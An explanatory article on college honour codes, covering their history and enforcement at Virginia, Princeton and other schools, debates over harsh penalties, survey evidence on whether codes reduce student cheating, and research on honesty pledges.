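# Honour codes and cheating: how a minority of cheaters can change a community's norm

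## What is an honour code, and how is one enforced?

An honour code is a set of rules that students pledge to follow and formally help enforce. Such codes are mainly American, and the best known are those of the University of Virginia, Princeton, Stanford and the US military academies. Students promise not to cheat, and at many colleges they also promise to report classmates who do. In return, teachers trust them and traditionally leave the room during exams.

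A student is taking a chemistry final with sixty classmates, and the instructor has handed out the papers and left. The student is stuck on a question and has a phone in her pocket. Whether she takes it out depends partly on her conscience and the penalty, but also on whether anyone nearby would notice and report her, and on what she thinks her classmates are doing.

Cheating here means giving or getting help that the rules of an assessment forbid, such as looking up an answer or letting a neighbour copy one. Proctoring is supervision of an exam by staff in the room. A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow largely because they believe others follow it and expect them to do the same. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, an equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. An exam room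 where everyone works honestly may be an equilibrium, but so may one where most students have a phone out and the instructor grades on a curve, because if only one student puts her phone away, she just drops in the ranking.

### What a code consists of

An honour system usually includes a written code, a student oath, a court of peers, unproctored exams and some expectation that students will report each other, according to *The Evolution of Collegiate Honor Codes* (Merhar, Fash and Kuncel, 2024). Penalties back up all of these.

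The oath is normally a pledge that students sign on the work itself. *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* (Jarrett and Gordin, 2026), a memo by two Princeton deans, reproduces the university's faculty rule, which requires every student to write out "I pledge my honor that I have not violated the Honor Code" and the instructor to insist on it. A pledge reminds students of the rule close to the moment of temptation, makes it harder to plead ignorance afterwards, and means that a student who cheats and signs has also lied.

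Under an honour code, teachers agree to leave exams unsupervised. Stanford's instructors, according to Stanford Magazine's *Whose Idea Was That?* (2003), also agreed to avoid setting work that tempts students to cheat, such as a closed-book take-home exam. The idea is that a student who would happily outwit a guard will feel worse about betraying someone's trust. Martin (2011), in *Honour codes*, recalls taking the kind of exam Stanford warned against when he studied physics at Rice University in Houston in the 1960s. He had three hours at home, without references, to complete a quantum mechanics paper. Nobody in the class solved one of the problems, and the teacher later admitted that he had left out a simplifying assumption. Martin takes this as proof that nobody had gone to the library. This is one memory from decades earlier, and a student who did go to the library might have found nothing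 useful, but it illustrates how much a teacher could trust students under an honour code.

Once the staff have left, the only witnesses are other students, so a code may impose a duty to report, which obliges students to report any cheating they see. Jarrett and Gordin explain that Princeton's faculty long saw this duty as a substitute for supervision. Where silence is an offence, the rule is called a non-toleration clause. For years, the Air Force Academy taught its cadets not to lie, steal or cheat, or to tolerate anyone who did. William & Mary, a university in Virginia, also counts failure to report a known offence as a violation. The duty to report is the part of a code that students most often ignore.

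The student court investigates accusations and rules on them. It is meant partly to make verdicts more legitimate, since students may accept a decision from their peers more readily than one from a dean. Martin adds that student judges tend to be tougher than academics because they see how cheating harms their honest classmates. But toughness can also weaken the court's legitimacy. Princeton University's *Report from the Honor System Review Committee* (2018) describes a perception that the students on its court were overly punitive and "out to get other students".

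Colleges have used penalties to deter students from cheating, to remove proven cheaters and to teach offenders to be honest. A penalty that suits one of these aims can suit another badly, so penalties have caused more argument than any other part of an honour code.

### Traditional codes, modified codes and integrity policies

Researchers usually sort colleges by how much of this package they have.

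| | Traditional honour code | Modified honour code | Ordinary integrity policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Signed | Yes | Usually none |
| Exams | Unsupervised | Supervision allowed | Supervised |
| Duty to report | Usually | Often none | Usually none |
| Who judges | A student-run court | Students take part | Instructors and administrators |

Real colleges fit the columns only loosely. Virginia has a student court and a pledge, but its students dropped the non-toleration clause in the 1970s, according to a handbook from the UVA Honor Committee, the elected body that runs the system. In 2003, Stanford had unsupervised exams and a mixed court of four students, one professor and one administrator. In 2026, Princeton put staff back in the exam room but kept the rest of its honour code.

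Colleges use the term "honour code" loosely. Merhar and colleagues complain that some apply it to a plain integrity policy, which probably explains why counts differ so much. They cite more than 1,000 American institutions with some type of code by the 1990s, about 27% of the total, while Stanford Magazine put the number at only about 100 in 2003. The same loose labelling affects any survey that compares "code" with "non-code" colleges.

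*Are Honor Codes Still Necessary?*, a 2017 essay in The Hedgehog Review, describes what can happen without a code. Benjamin Diamond, who wrote it, had been a teaching assistant in mathematics at Johns Hopkins University, which had given up its code decades before. He describes plenty of cheating despite proctored exams and identity checks. When he found that four students had copied a homework answer from a website, he had to gather evidence and extract confessions himself, and a dean declined to take the matter further. Diamond is an aggrieved party describing a single department, but his complaint is still useful because it is about the lack of a body to handle cases and has little to do with trust.

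### From gentlemen's honour to exam rules

William & Mary dates its honour code to 1779, which would make it the oldest in the country, though its own library traces the present system of honour councils to the 1920s. The early codes had little to do with exams. Merhar and colleagues describe them as a defence of a gentleman's reputation in a time of duels, meant to keep anyone from questioning a student's word. The codes ranked loyalty to fellow students above academic honesty and sometimes interfered with rules against cheating.

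In 1840 a student at the University of Virginia shot and killed John A.G. Davis, a law professor who was trying to quell a disturbance on campus. The killing led to the university's honour system, which began two years later as a way to ease relations between students and faculty. *Honor System and Faculty*, from the university's faculty handbook, describes it as the oldest entirely student-run honour system in the country.

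Princeton's honour code was about exams from the start. Cheating in them was commonplace before 1893, and a history of the system describes "continuous sly warfare between the professor and the student". In 1892 students persuaded some of the faculty to try something else, and in January 1893 the faculty resolved to stop supervising exams and have each student sign a declaration instead. The resolution was to hold "until due notice be given to the contrary", so the faculty could still reverse it. Undergraduates adopted a constitution for the system in 1895. The trustees' minutes from that year describe exams as purer than ever before, but also record the cases of three students who had cheated in them. Princeton's 2018 reviewers write that the warfare ceased almost at once, but their sources for the period are the college's own minutes and a history of the system, and nobody was measuring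 cheating in the 1890s.

Enforcement was rougher at the military academies. In the 1870s, West Point cadets formed a "Vigilance Committee" that hazed suspects and shunned them until they left; the academy recognised an official Honor Committee only in 1922. The administration made cheating an honour violation there in 1905. That same year, a midshipman at the Naval Academy died in a fistfight over honour, and President Theodore Roosevelt had the code abolished and its standards written into ordinary regulations. West Point formally made dismissal the only penalty in 1935 and dropped that rule in 1977. The Air Force Academy had dropped the same rule in 1960, and in 1990 it began putting offenders on six months' probation with remedial training.

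Honour codes also spread quickly among civilian colleges. In a 1915 survey, 125 of 425 colleges claimed to have an honour system. Some attempts collapsed because students would not report each other, including Stanford's first, in the 1890s. Traditional codes became harder to run as colleges grew. The average American college had about 244 students in 1900 and nearly 4,000 by the 1990s, and Merhar and colleagues note that codes are hardest to sustain where the sense of community is weak. Donald McCabe, whose surveys dominate the field, founded the Center for Academic Integrity in 1992 to promote honour codes. From that decade on, larger universities adopted modified codes, which keep the pledge and a role for students in hearings but allow instructors to supervise exams.

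### One accusation at Princeton

Suppose a Princeton student looks up during a midterm and sees a classmate reading from a phone. The 2018 review describes what happens next under that year's rules, though some details may have changed since. Jarrett and Gordin wrote in 2026 that supervision would not change the court's procedures or the right of appeal.

1. The student reports the suspicion to the Honor Committee, a body of undergraduates that had fifteen members in 2018. Teaching staff who come across a suspected breach must pass it to the same committee.
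2. Two investigators from the committee look into it. The case can go to a hearing only if they find support for the accusation that is independent of the original report.
3. The investigators email the accused student. Since an amendment of December 2017 they must state in the first contact whether they are writing to a witness or to the "student in question"; before that they could hold this back until just before the interview. Under the new practice the email goes out half an hour before investigators are free to meet, and no later than 8 pm, so that nobody has to spend a day or a night waiting. It names a peer representative who can explain the procedure.
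4. If there is a hearing, the investigators attend but have no vote. The panel finds the student responsible only by 7–0 or 6–1, and its members must be "overwhelmingly convinced" that the student ought reasonably to have understood that the act broke the code.
5. The committee recommends a penalty. For a first offence of cheating this is typically a one-year suspension, and for a second, expulsion. Writing on after time is up usually brings probation until graduation.
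6. The student may appeal to the dean of the college, who checks among other things whether the committee followed its own procedure.

Few reports end in a finding of responsibility. Between autumn 2014 and autumn 2017 the committee received 88 reports, held 36 hearings and found 21 students responsible. Outcomes varied widely by type of offence. Of 15 reports of copying from a neighbour, two reached a hearing. All six reports of students altering an exam paper before returning it for regrading reached a hearing, and four ended in a finding. The altered paper is itself evidence, whereas copying from a neighbour usually leaves only one witness's word, so step 2 probably stops most of those cases. Reports of forbidden aids, the category that includes phone use, fell in between. Of these 36 reports, 15 reached a hearing and seven ended in a finding, five of which meant a year away.

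The Honor Committee hears only cases from in-class exams, tests and quizzes. Papers, problem sets and take-home exams go to the Faculty-Student Committee on Discipline, which in 2018 consisted of six professors, eight undergraduates and several deans. The reviewers thought this division awkward and found mainly historical reasons for it.

The reviewers also had to work out who had authority over the system. In December 2017 Princeton's undergraduates had voted for four changes to it, with between 84% and 90% in favour. One would have cut the standard penalty for a first offence from suspension to probation. The administration accepted one change, the rule about the first email, and sent the other three to a faculty committee; the reviewers advised against adopting them. Under the university's bylaws, the trustees are responsible for discipline and have delegated it to the president and faculty.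 The students run their court by permission, though many had believed they could amend the rules themselves.

### Virginia gives up the single sanction

For most of its history, Virginia's court had one penalty, permanent expulsion, which people there called "the single sanction". It applied to students who lied, cheated or stole, if the court judged the offence serious enough. The first recorded trial, in 1851, ended in expulsion, but students didn't put the rule in writing until the constitution of 1977, according to The Cavalier Daily's *Honor Committee Chair cancels meetings for the rest of the term* (2022).

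*Leave But Come Back*, an article in the university's alumni publication, Virginia Magazine, counts 17 student votes on softening the penalty since 1972. One that passed in 2013 created the "informed retraction", which let a student who confessed within seven days of the accusation leave for two semesters and then return. Expulsion became rare after that. Over the eight academic years to spring 2021, the system removed 175 students: 149 took the suspension, 11 admitted guilt and left the university, and 15, or about two a year, were expelled after a trial.

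The rule itself fell in March 2022. University of Virginia's *UVA Students Vote to Change Honor Sanction From Expulsion to Two-Semester Suspension* gives the result: 4,811 votes in favour, about 80%, on a turnout of just under 24%. The amendment replaced the word "permanently" with "for two full semesters". Virginia still had a single penalty, then, only a milder one, and it lasted for little more than a year. (Accounts that have expulsion as the only penalty until 2023, which are common in the student press, skip this step.)

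In March 2023 students voted again. Turnout was almost the same, and 5,444 of 6,138 voters (88.7%) approved a new constitution (The Cavalier Daily, *Tichara Robertson wins presidential election, Honor Committee's historic multi-sanction system passes*, 2023). It took effect on 1 July 2023. The new constitution brought back expulsion, now as one option among many (Kelly, *Honor Vote Restores Expulsion Option in New Multi-Sanction System*, 2023).

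Under the UVA Honor Committee's *Honor Committee Constitution* (2023), a panel of five committee members and seven randomly chosen students decides whether an accused student is guilty. At least three-quarters of them must be satisfied, beyond a reasonable doubt, that the accused did the act and knew or should have known that it might be an offence. A majority must also agree that the act was significant, meaning that the community could not openly tolerate it. The five committee members then choose the penalty, and four of them must agree. They may not consider expulsion if five of the seven students think the offence does not deserve it, unless the accused has offended before. A student who confesses in time cannot be expelled.

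Penalties short of expulsion vary widely. The UVA Honor Committee's *Guilty Panel for Sanction Overview* lists an apology letter, a written reflection, a seven-week ethics seminar, a note on the transcript, and suspension for one to four semesters. Anyone who fails to complete a lesser penalty faces permanent removal. According to The Cavalier Daily's *Three semesters later* (2024), by the end of 2024 the committee had used the seminar in at least 18 cases that would all have meant suspension under the old rule, and its members worried that they had too few options between a seminar and a suspension.

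Other colleges already had graduated penalties of this kind. William & Mary sets a presumptive level for each type of violation, which a panel can adjust. Across all its honour councils, 118 reports led to 80 findings of responsibility, and the main penalties included 34 probations, nine suspensions and one permanent dismissal (William & Mary, 2026). The most common outcomes at Kansas State University are lighter still. Its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) lists 145 students who got a zero on the assignment and 84 who received an XF, a failing grade that marks dishonesty as the reason. It also lists expulsion among the outcomes for students who had broken the pledge more than once.

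### Do harsh penalties deter?

Supporters of harsh penalties argue that fewer students will cheat if they can be expelled for it, and that this matters most where no supervisor is watching. Merhar and colleagues, drawing on McCabe's surveys, conclude that a code works only if wrongdoers expect to be caught and severely punished. Virginia's defenders also argued that even if expulsion deterred nobody, it would protect the community by removing people who had shown that they would break its trust.

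The reply is that students, professors and juries have to carry out the threat, and they may refuse. The penalty that a cheater can expect is roughly a product:

*expected penalty = chance that someone notices × chance that they report it × chance that the court convicts × severity*

A harsher penalty deters better only if the chance that a noticed cheater is reported and convicted doesn't fall by a larger factor than the severity rises. Suppose, hypothetically, that expulsion has a severity of 100 and a two-semester suspension 40. If witnesses report 5% of the cheating they notice under expulsion, and the court convicts half of those reported, a noticed cheater faces an expected penalty of 100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5. If suspension raises reporting to 12.5% and convictions to 70%, the expected penalty is 40 × 0.125 × 0.7 = 3.5, and suspension deters better. If it raises reporting only to 6% and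 convictions to 60%, the expected penalty is 1.44, and expulsion deters better. With these severities, suspension deters better only if it makes punishment more than two and a half times as likely. The dispute is therefore largely an empirical one about how much harsh penalties discourage witnesses from reporting and courts from convicting.

In a 2012 survey at Virginia, summarised in Virginia Magazine's *Honor Committee proposes change to system*, 63% of students were hesitant to report violations and cited unease with the single sanction. A 2018 audit found that the sanction would deter 45% of students and one in five professors from reporting, according to C-VILLE Weekly's *Honor crimes*. These findings reflect what people said they would do, and a harsh penalty is a more flattering reason for silence than not wanting to be a snitch. Princeton's reviewers did not run a survey, but students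 gave them the same explanation, even though the standard penalty there was a year's suspension. The reviewers said students had been reluctant to report for as long as the system had existed.

There is less evidence about juries. Jim Ryan, Virginia's president at the time, wrote in Virginia Magazine's *Change can reinvigorate the Honor System* that guilty verdicts had dropped along with case numbers. He added that students described a reluctance to convict because expulsion seemed excessive, but he called this anecdotal. The results from the short period when suspension replaced expulsion don't fit his account well. Aziz (2023), who chaired the Honor Committee, reported twelve new cases between December 2022 and May 2023 and four hearings, in which student panels acquitted all five of the accused. One student had handed in a final project that, according to the prosecution, consisted of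 copied online articles with no citations, but the panel decided that the student had not knowingly cheated. Removing expulsion did not by itself produce convictions, perhaps because the evidence in these cases was weak or because jurors still thought a year's suspension was too severe.

Reports rose after the graduated penalties were introduced. The committee counted 27 between May and December 2023 and 101 in the academic year 2025–26, with an increase in every term since the change (The Cavalier Daily, *Honor Committee releases case summaries*, 2026). Professors can now report a student for checking homework answers online without getting that student suspended, which gives them an obvious reason to come forward, as critics of the single sanction had predicted. But AI chatbots came into every course in the same years, so there may have been more cheating to report, and the committee was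 working to make itself better known. The totals don't show how much each of these causes contributed to the rise.

A rise in reports also does not show whether deterrence improved, because penalties fell at the same time, in many cases from a year's absence to a seminar and a letter. In the formula, reporting may have tripled while severity fell by more than a factor of three. Cohen (2026) makes roughly this complaint in *The Honor Committee should rethink its approach to punishment*, a column in the student newspaper, arguing that many sanctions have become so restorative that they leave little room for accountability or deterrence and may even encourage offenders to try again.

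Many students favoured reform on grounds of fairness, whatever its effect on cheating. Gabrielle Bray, who chaired the committee during the 2023 vote, told Kelly that a suspension is a gap year for one student and a year of working at home for another, and that it can put an international student's visa at risk. Christopher Benos, the law student who led the 2022 campaign, objected that underrepresented students had been expelled disproportionately. The same penalty can harm some students much more than others, and so deter them more. Classmates may also be least willing to report the students who would lose the most from a year away.

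## Do colleges with honour codes have less cheating?

Students at colleges with honour codes admit to less cheating than students elsewhere. American surveys have found this repeatedly since the 1960s, and the gap is large for exams. It is much less clear that the codes cause the gap, because students choose their colleges and because nearly all the figures come from students reporting their own cheating.

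### Four decades of surveys

William Bowers, a sociologist, published the first large survey of cheating in 1964. He questioned about 5,000 students at 99 colleges and universities, according to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Character Virtues and College Students*. Three-quarters admitted to at least one form of cheating and more than half admitted to at least two, far more than college leaders had supposed. Students at colleges with honour codes admitted to less cheating. These rates are now dated, and some of the students' habits have changed. According to Santa Clara University's *Cheating Themselves*, 11% of Bowers's students said they had worked together on an assignment when the professor had forbidden it, compared with 49% of the students McCabe surveyed in 1993.

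McCabe and Linda Treviño, who had both been undergraduates under honour codes, returned to Bowers's finding almost thirty years later. Their paper *Academic dishonesty* (1993) used replies from 6,096 students at 31 colleges, 14 of which had codes. They started their search for colleges with 33 institutions that had taken part in a 1988 conference on honour systems at Princeton, so the code colleges were probably ones that took their codes seriously. About five years later they repeated the survey. In both rounds, students at code colleges admitted to less of each of nine kinds of dishonesty.

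The later questionnaire ended by inviting students to comment on cheating at their college. More than 1,700 of almost 4,300 respondents did, many at length, and McCabe, Treviño and Kenneth Butterfield analysed the comments in 1999. *Academic integrity on college campuses* (Williams, Tanner and colleagues, 2012) summarises their conclusion, which was that the code itself may matter less than the discussions, efforts to promote honesty and change in campus culture that come with it. Students who bother to write a comment are not typical, but the researchers favoured codes and had little reason to play down the code itself.

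In 2002 the same three researchers published a survey of 21 colleges, including some with modified codes. Students under those codes also admitted to less cheating than those at colleges with no code. Santa Clara University's *Do Honor Codes Work* describes how Gary Pavela and a group of students at the University of Maryland had designed one of these codes by keeping the parts of the traditional system they thought worked: student leadership, education, and serious penalties short of automatic expulsion. A study that put eight invented cases of dishonesty to 758 students was less favourable to modified codes. Students under traditional codes judged the behaviour more dishonest, and were more likely to say they would report it, than students under modified codes or none.

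The most quoted figures, which come from none of these papers, are that 23% of students at colleges with traditional codes admitted to serious cheating in a test or exam in the past year, against 45% at colleges with no code. Williams and colleagues attribute them to McCabe and Pavela, who published them in 2005 in Inside Higher Ed, a news site about universities. McCabe strongly supported honour codes and Pavela had helped to design one, so neither was neutral, but the figures agree with McCabe's other results. His surveys of more than 12,000 students on 48 campuses showed up to 50% less cheating on tests at colleges with codes, and a quarter to a third less on written work.

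It is also a high number for a system that leaves students alone in the exam room, since 23% admitted to serious cheating within a single year. But the figure measures how many students cheated, not how often, so a student who once glanced at a neighbour's paper may count the same as one who cheats every week. Vandehey, Diekhoff and LaBeff's *College Cheating* cites a study in which 31% of students had cheated on an exam or paper during one semester, but 9% of the students committed 75% of the acts. A code could therefore deter many occasional cheaters and still leave most of the cheating in place.

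Two rounds of McCabe's survey let us compare one kind of cheating with another. Kansas State University's *Student Academic Dishonesty Survey Preliminary Report* gives the national results for autumn 1999, and *Academic Integrity in Undergraduate Life at Duke University* (Ruderman and Kiss, 2006) gives those for autumn 2005.

| Percentage of students who had at least once... | Code, 1999 | No code, 1999 | Code, 2005 | No code, 2005 |
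|---|---|---|---|---|
| seen someone cheat in a test | 36 | 56 | 23 | 42 |
| got questions or answers from someone who had taken the test | 33 | 53 | 8 | 21 |
| worked with others on an individual assignment | 39 | 48 | 24 | 40 |
| received substantial forbidden help | 23 | 26 | 21 | 28 |
| copied a few sentences without a footnote | 36 | 45 | 28 | 35 |
| invented or falsified a bibliography | 16 | 23 | 8 | 13 |
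| falsified lab data | 28 | 22 | 11 | 21 |

These rates date from before students carried smartphones into exams. McCabe also surveyed different colleges in the two years and changed some of the questions. In 2005 he asked about lab data separately from research data, and the copying figures for that year cover electronic sources only. The table is therefore better for comparing colleges within a year than for measuring change between years.

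In 1999 the gap between colleges with and without codes was widest for cheating in the exam room. At code colleges 8% of students admitted copying from a neighbour who knew about it, compared with 20% elsewhere, and 12% admitted helping someone cheat on a test, compared with 25%. The two groups hardly differed on forbidden help with assignments, and a larger share of students at code colleges admitted faking lab data. About half the students in each group did not regard faking lab data as serious cheating. Perhaps a code has little effect on behaviour that students don't consider dishonest.

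If the codes did reduce cheating, they probably didn't do it mainly by raising the expected penalty. In the 1999 survey, students at code colleges did not think cheaters were more likely to be caught: 49% rated the chance as low or very low, compared with 48% elsewhere. They weren't under less pressure either, as only 14% said that competition for grades was low, compared with 29% at colleges without a code. Their attitudes to cheating differed more. At code colleges 17% thought that copying from an unaware neighbour in a test was not serious, compared with 32% elsewhere, and 53% thought students should be responsible for monitoring each other, compared with 32%.

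### Colleges that broke the pattern

Among the colleges that McCabe and Treviño surveyed for their 1993 paper, the one with the least cheating had no honour code, and one with a hundred-year-old code had some of the most. *The Importance of an Honor Code Culture*, a web page from the exam-supervision company ProctorFree, reports an explanation. The college without a code had made clear to students that it took cheating seriously, and had encouraged them to learn and follow the rules. The college with the old code had stopped explaining it to new students. On this view, a college can have an honour code culture without a code, and having a code doesn't guarantee that culture.

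This is plausible, but with only two colleges, almost any difference between them could be the explanation. The claim that culture prevents cheating is also circular if the only sign of a good culture is that few students cheat. Researchers would need to measure culture separately, which the 1999 survey does to a small extent. At colleges without a code, 43% of students said that their fellow students understood the rules poorly, compared with 28% at colleges with one.

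Stanford is a different sort of exception, because it had an honour code throughout. In surveys there, the share of students who said they had seen cheating during an exam more than once was 11% in 1961, 41% in 1976 and 20% in 2003, according to Stanford Magazine's *Honor, Then and Now* (2012), which warns that the surveys differed in format, response rate and the students they covered. Even allowing generously for those differences, the swing at this one university was about as large as the gap between code and non-code colleges in McCabe's data. The code did not keep cheating at Stanford at a constant level, and whatever drove it up between 1961 and 1976 proved reversible.

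Colleges without codes vary too. In 2011, Williams and colleagues surveyed 562 undergraduates, most of them studying business or applied science, at a regional university with no honour code. Two-thirds admitted to some misconduct in the past year, mostly unauthorised collaboration, but only 28% admitted to the more serious and clearly intentional kinds. That figure is much closer to the 23% for traditional codes than to the 45% for colleges without one, even though their list of serious offences was broader than McCabe and Pavela's, covering cheating on written work as well as on tests.

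Hall and colleagues, who interviewed students and staff at three state universities, concluded that an honour code is only a mild deterrent and that students are more likely to cheat when they believe the campus culture tolerates it. McCabe, Treviño and Butterfield came to a similar view from survey research. *Cheating in academic institutions*, their 2001 review of ten years of research, describes students' perceptions of their peers' behaviour as the most powerful influence on cheating, and codes and other integrity programmes as a significant one. This could explain the old-code college and the Stanford of 1976, if students there had come to believe that others were cheating.

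### Is it the code, or the students who choose it?

Honest students may prefer colleges with honour codes, and those who intend to cheat may avoid them. Admissions officers may also favour applicants who take the code seriously. If so, these colleges would have less cheating even if their codes didn't stop anyone from cheating. McCabe partly agreed. After surveying nearly 200 campuses, he thought that codes seemed to attract students who did not cheat, and that students with strong pro-cheating attitudes seemed to seek out colleges without codes.

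The best reply to this objection is to follow one college as it adopts a code. Duke introduced the Duke Community Standard in autumn 2003, and Ruderman and Kiss compared surveys from 1995, 2000 and 2005. Between 2000 and 2005, the share of students admitting to unauthorised collaboration fell from 45% to 29%, the share who had obtained test questions from an earlier sitting fell from 24% to 8%, and the share who had faked a bibliography fell from 19% to 10%. Selection can't explain much of the drop. The 2005 survey covered sophomores, juniors and seniors, and probably only the sophomores had much chance to choose Duke because of the code, since the seniors had enrolled before it existed and the juniors had enrolled a year before it took effect.

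But something other than the code may have contributed to these falls. Two of the three offences were already declining before Duke had a code. Between 1995 and 2000, obtaining test questions fell from 36% to 24% and faking bibliographies from 29% to 19%. Only collaboration began to fall after 2000. Forbidden help with assignments stayed at 21% to 23% throughout. McCabe also gave Ruderman and Kiss a comparison with two other colleges that had codes and took part in both the 2000 and 2005 surveys. One had run a campaign for integrity like Duke's, and its drop in test questions and faked bibliographies was almost identical to Duke's. The other had run no such campaign, and its rates fell less. Three colleges are too few to be sure, but this suggests that a code with a campaign reduces cheating more than a code alone.

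Supporters of codes also appeal to statistical controls. McCabe and Treviño's models included students' ratings of how well they understood the rules, how likely a cheater was to be reported, how severe the penalties were and how much their peers cheated. These controls address some rival explanations, but they do little to correct for selection. If honest applicants prefer code colleges, the models may attribute to the code honesty that those students already had, because they don't measure how honest students were before they arrived. The controls can also lead the models to understate what a code does. If a code works by convincing students that their classmates are honest, comparing only students with the same beliefs about their classmates will remove much of the code's real effect.

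### Can anyone trust what students admit?

*Experimental Design to Examine the Effectiveness of Honor Codes* reports that published estimates of cheating, all based on students' own reports, range from 4% to 100%. Much of this variation comes from what researchers count as cheating and over what period, but wording also matters. In *An Empirical Examination of Undergraduate Academic Dishonesty within the Context of Semantics*, McClough and Heinfeldt (2023) surveyed students at a small Midwestern university and found that they treated "cheating" and "unauthorized assistance" as different things. The students also admitted to giving forbidden help more than to receiving it. Some of that gap may be real, since one student can have several helpers, but some probably arises because helping a friend is less embarrassing to admit.

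The survey format may also affect how much cheating students admit. At Duke in 2005, 26% of those who answered online admitted to copying a few sentences from an electronic source, compared with 36% of those who answered on paper. Only 81 students answered on paper, so the difference could be chance. *Cheating and Honor* (McCabe, 2024) reports that admitted cheating has declined since Bowers's time in most of the behaviours that both men measured. McCabe listed the move from paper to web surveys as one possible reason, because students may suspect that online answers can be traced. The survey format may also have affected Duke's before-and-after figures.

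Self-reports give a reliable comparison between colleges if the error in them is similar at each one. They are usually defended on that assumption, but students may be less candid where honesty is prized. A student who has signed a pledge and belongs to a college that is proud of its code has more reason to be ashamed of cheating, and may not want to let the college down even on an anonymous form.

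It is possible to work out how much less candid they would have to be. The reported rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of cheaters who admit it:

*reported rate = true rate × candour*

If serious exam cheating were equally common at both kinds of college, the whole gap between 23% and 45% would come from concealment. Cheaters at colleges with a traditional code would then be about half as likely (23/45) to admit it as cheaters elsewhere. For example, if 80% of cheaters at colleges without a code admit it, the true rate is about 56%, and only 41% of cheaters at code colleges admit it. That is a large difference for an anonymous survey. A smaller difference is easy to believe, and it would mean that codes reduce cheating less than the raw figures suggest.

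Students' reports of cheating by others provide a check, since they don't require students to admit to cheating themselves. These reports also show a gap. In 1999, 36% of students at code colleges said they had seen someone cheat in a test, against 56% elsewhere, and in 2005 the figures were 23% and 42%. This is good evidence, but where a code obliges students to report cheating, a student who says she saw it may be admitting that she broke the rules by keeping quiet. In the 1999 survey, only 6% of students at code colleges had ever reported anyone. Colleges' conduct records would be no better as a check, because they reflect how often people report cheating as much as how often it happens.

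Comparing helpers with copiers gives a second, rougher check. If students are more reluctant to admit copying than helping, and a code increases that difference, code colleges should have fewer admitted copiers for each admitted helper. In 1999 they did. At code colleges, 8% of students admitted copying and 12% admitted helping, or 0.67 copiers per helper. At colleges without codes, the figures were 20% and 25%, or 0.8 copiers per helper. Raising the code colleges' ratio to 0.8 would put copying there at 9.6%, still less than half the rate elsewhere. The calculation assumes that students at both kinds of college are equally candid about helping, which they may not be, but it suggests that extra shame about copying accounts for only a small part of the gap.

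### Few colleges, and mostly small ones

The surveys cover thousands of students but not many colleges. This matters because a code belongs to a college, and students at the same college share teachers, friends and rules. The 6,096 students in the 1993 study came from 31 colleges, about 197 from each. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample by a "design effect":

*design effect = 1 + (students per college − 1) × ρ*

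Here ρ measures how alike students at the same college are, from 0 (no more alike than students at different colleges) to 1 (identical). If ρ were 0.05, the design effect would be about 10.8, and the 6,096 students would provide as much information about codes as roughly 565 independent ones. The 0.05 is only an illustration, but whatever the true value, there are just 14 code colleges and 17 others, so two or three unusual colleges can move the averages a good deal. The two exceptions in the same data show that such colleges exist.

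The difference between colleges with and without honour codes is unlikely to be a fluke, because it has recurred in the same direction across surveys of different colleges. Bowers surveyed 99 colleges, and McCabe's surveys in the early 1990s, the mid-1990s, 1999 and 2005 drew on changing sets of colleges. Only three of the 15 code colleges in the 2005 survey had also taken part in 2000. But one researcher ran nearly all the later surveys with much the same questions, so a flaw in the questionnaire, or a tendency for colleges proud of their codes to volunteer, could have affected the results each time.

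College size could also explain the difference. Traditional codes are most common at small residential colleges, where cheating may be rarer anyway because people know each other. Minding the Campus' *The Problem With Honor Codes* (2014), an opinion piece, names Davidson College as the kind of campus where codes work well, but argues that most American students attend large institutions where they are anonymous to teachers and classmates. Larger campuses adopted modified codes, and students there still admitted to less cheating than students at colleges with no code. This makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to size, but modified codes also allow supervision, which may account for some of their advantage.

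Many students can break an honour code undetected even at a small college where most people know each other. At Middlebury College in Vermont, a student surveyed 377 others for an economics class, and 35% admitted to breaking the college's honour code at least once in 2012–13. Of these, 97% had not been caught, according to The Middlebury Campus' *Cheating Hardly a Secret*. The 35% figure includes minor violations, so it cannot be compared with McCabe and Pavela's 23% for serious cheating in exams.

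### Classrooms, and surveys since 2020

An experiment would avoid most of these problems, but nobody can hand out honour codes to colleges by lottery and wait twenty years. A teacher can, however, run one class under honour-code rules and another without them. Konheim-Kalkstein, Stellmack and Shilkey published a comparison of this kind in 2008, from a university that had no code, and their results favoured the honour-code classes. Since all the students had chosen the same university, the code can't have attracted them there. But a course that lasts one term has no student court or tradition, so it tests only a thin version of a code. (Researchers have also run randomised tests of pledges, which isolate one part of a code.)

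*Honor Codes and Perceptions of Cheating* (2026) examines a college that moved from a looser honour policy towards a traditional code. It concludes that if students become more aware of cheating and more watchful, punishment becomes more certain, which may reduce cheating. The 1999 figures suggest a different mechanism, since students under codes thought detection no more likely than other students did. Perhaps a change in the rules makes students alert for a while and the effect fades once the code is familiar, which would also fit the hundred-year-old code that had stopped working.

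Surveys since the start of the pandemic have measured students' opinions of codes more than how much students cheat. In the Student Voice survey, which Inside Higher Ed reported while many courses were still online, two-thirds of students agreed at least somewhat that an honour code encourages people to behave more ethically. In addition, 44% said it was very or somewhat easy to cheat on online tests, and 71% had taken one under online supervision. Students who said codes make people more ethical may have been thinking of other people, and may be wrong about them. Surveys that compare cheating rates at colleges with and without codes could settle the question, but they mostly date from 2005 or earlier. At that time, a student who wanted help in an exam usually needed a neighbour, a crib sheet or a friend who had already sat the paper, and a classmate had some chance of noticing. Students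 can now use a phone or a chatbot without an accomplice, so the gap between colleges with and without codes may have widened or closed since then.

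## Does signing a pledge make people more honest?

A pledge is easier to test than a whole honour code because researchers can choose at random which students in an exam sign a promise not to cheat. Honest students then can't select themselves into the pledge group, so a clear difference in cheating must come from the pledge. Most of these experiments also detect cheating directly instead of relying on what students admit. They suggest that a pledge makes people slightly more honest on average, but the effect varies a lot with the wording. In one experiment in real exams, students who had signed copied more than those who hadn't.

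Someone who signs a pledge or takes an oath makes a promise. Researchers have also tested reminders, which only restate a rule, and warnings, which announce a penalty. Pledges, reminders and warnings can have different effects even when they concern the same forbidden behaviour.

### Cheating without feeling like a cheat

Much of the case for pledges goes back to a theory that Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely published in 2008. It holds that people want to gain by cheating but also want to keep thinking of themselves as honest, so they cheat in ways they can excuse. Someone who would never take a dollar from a friend's wallet may take the friend's pen. On this theory, people who have just promised to be honest find it harder to cheat and still think well of themselves. In *Deterring Cheating in Online Environments*, Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues (2015) describe one calculation about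 what people stand to gain or lose by cheating and another about self-image, which is the one a pledge is supposed to change.

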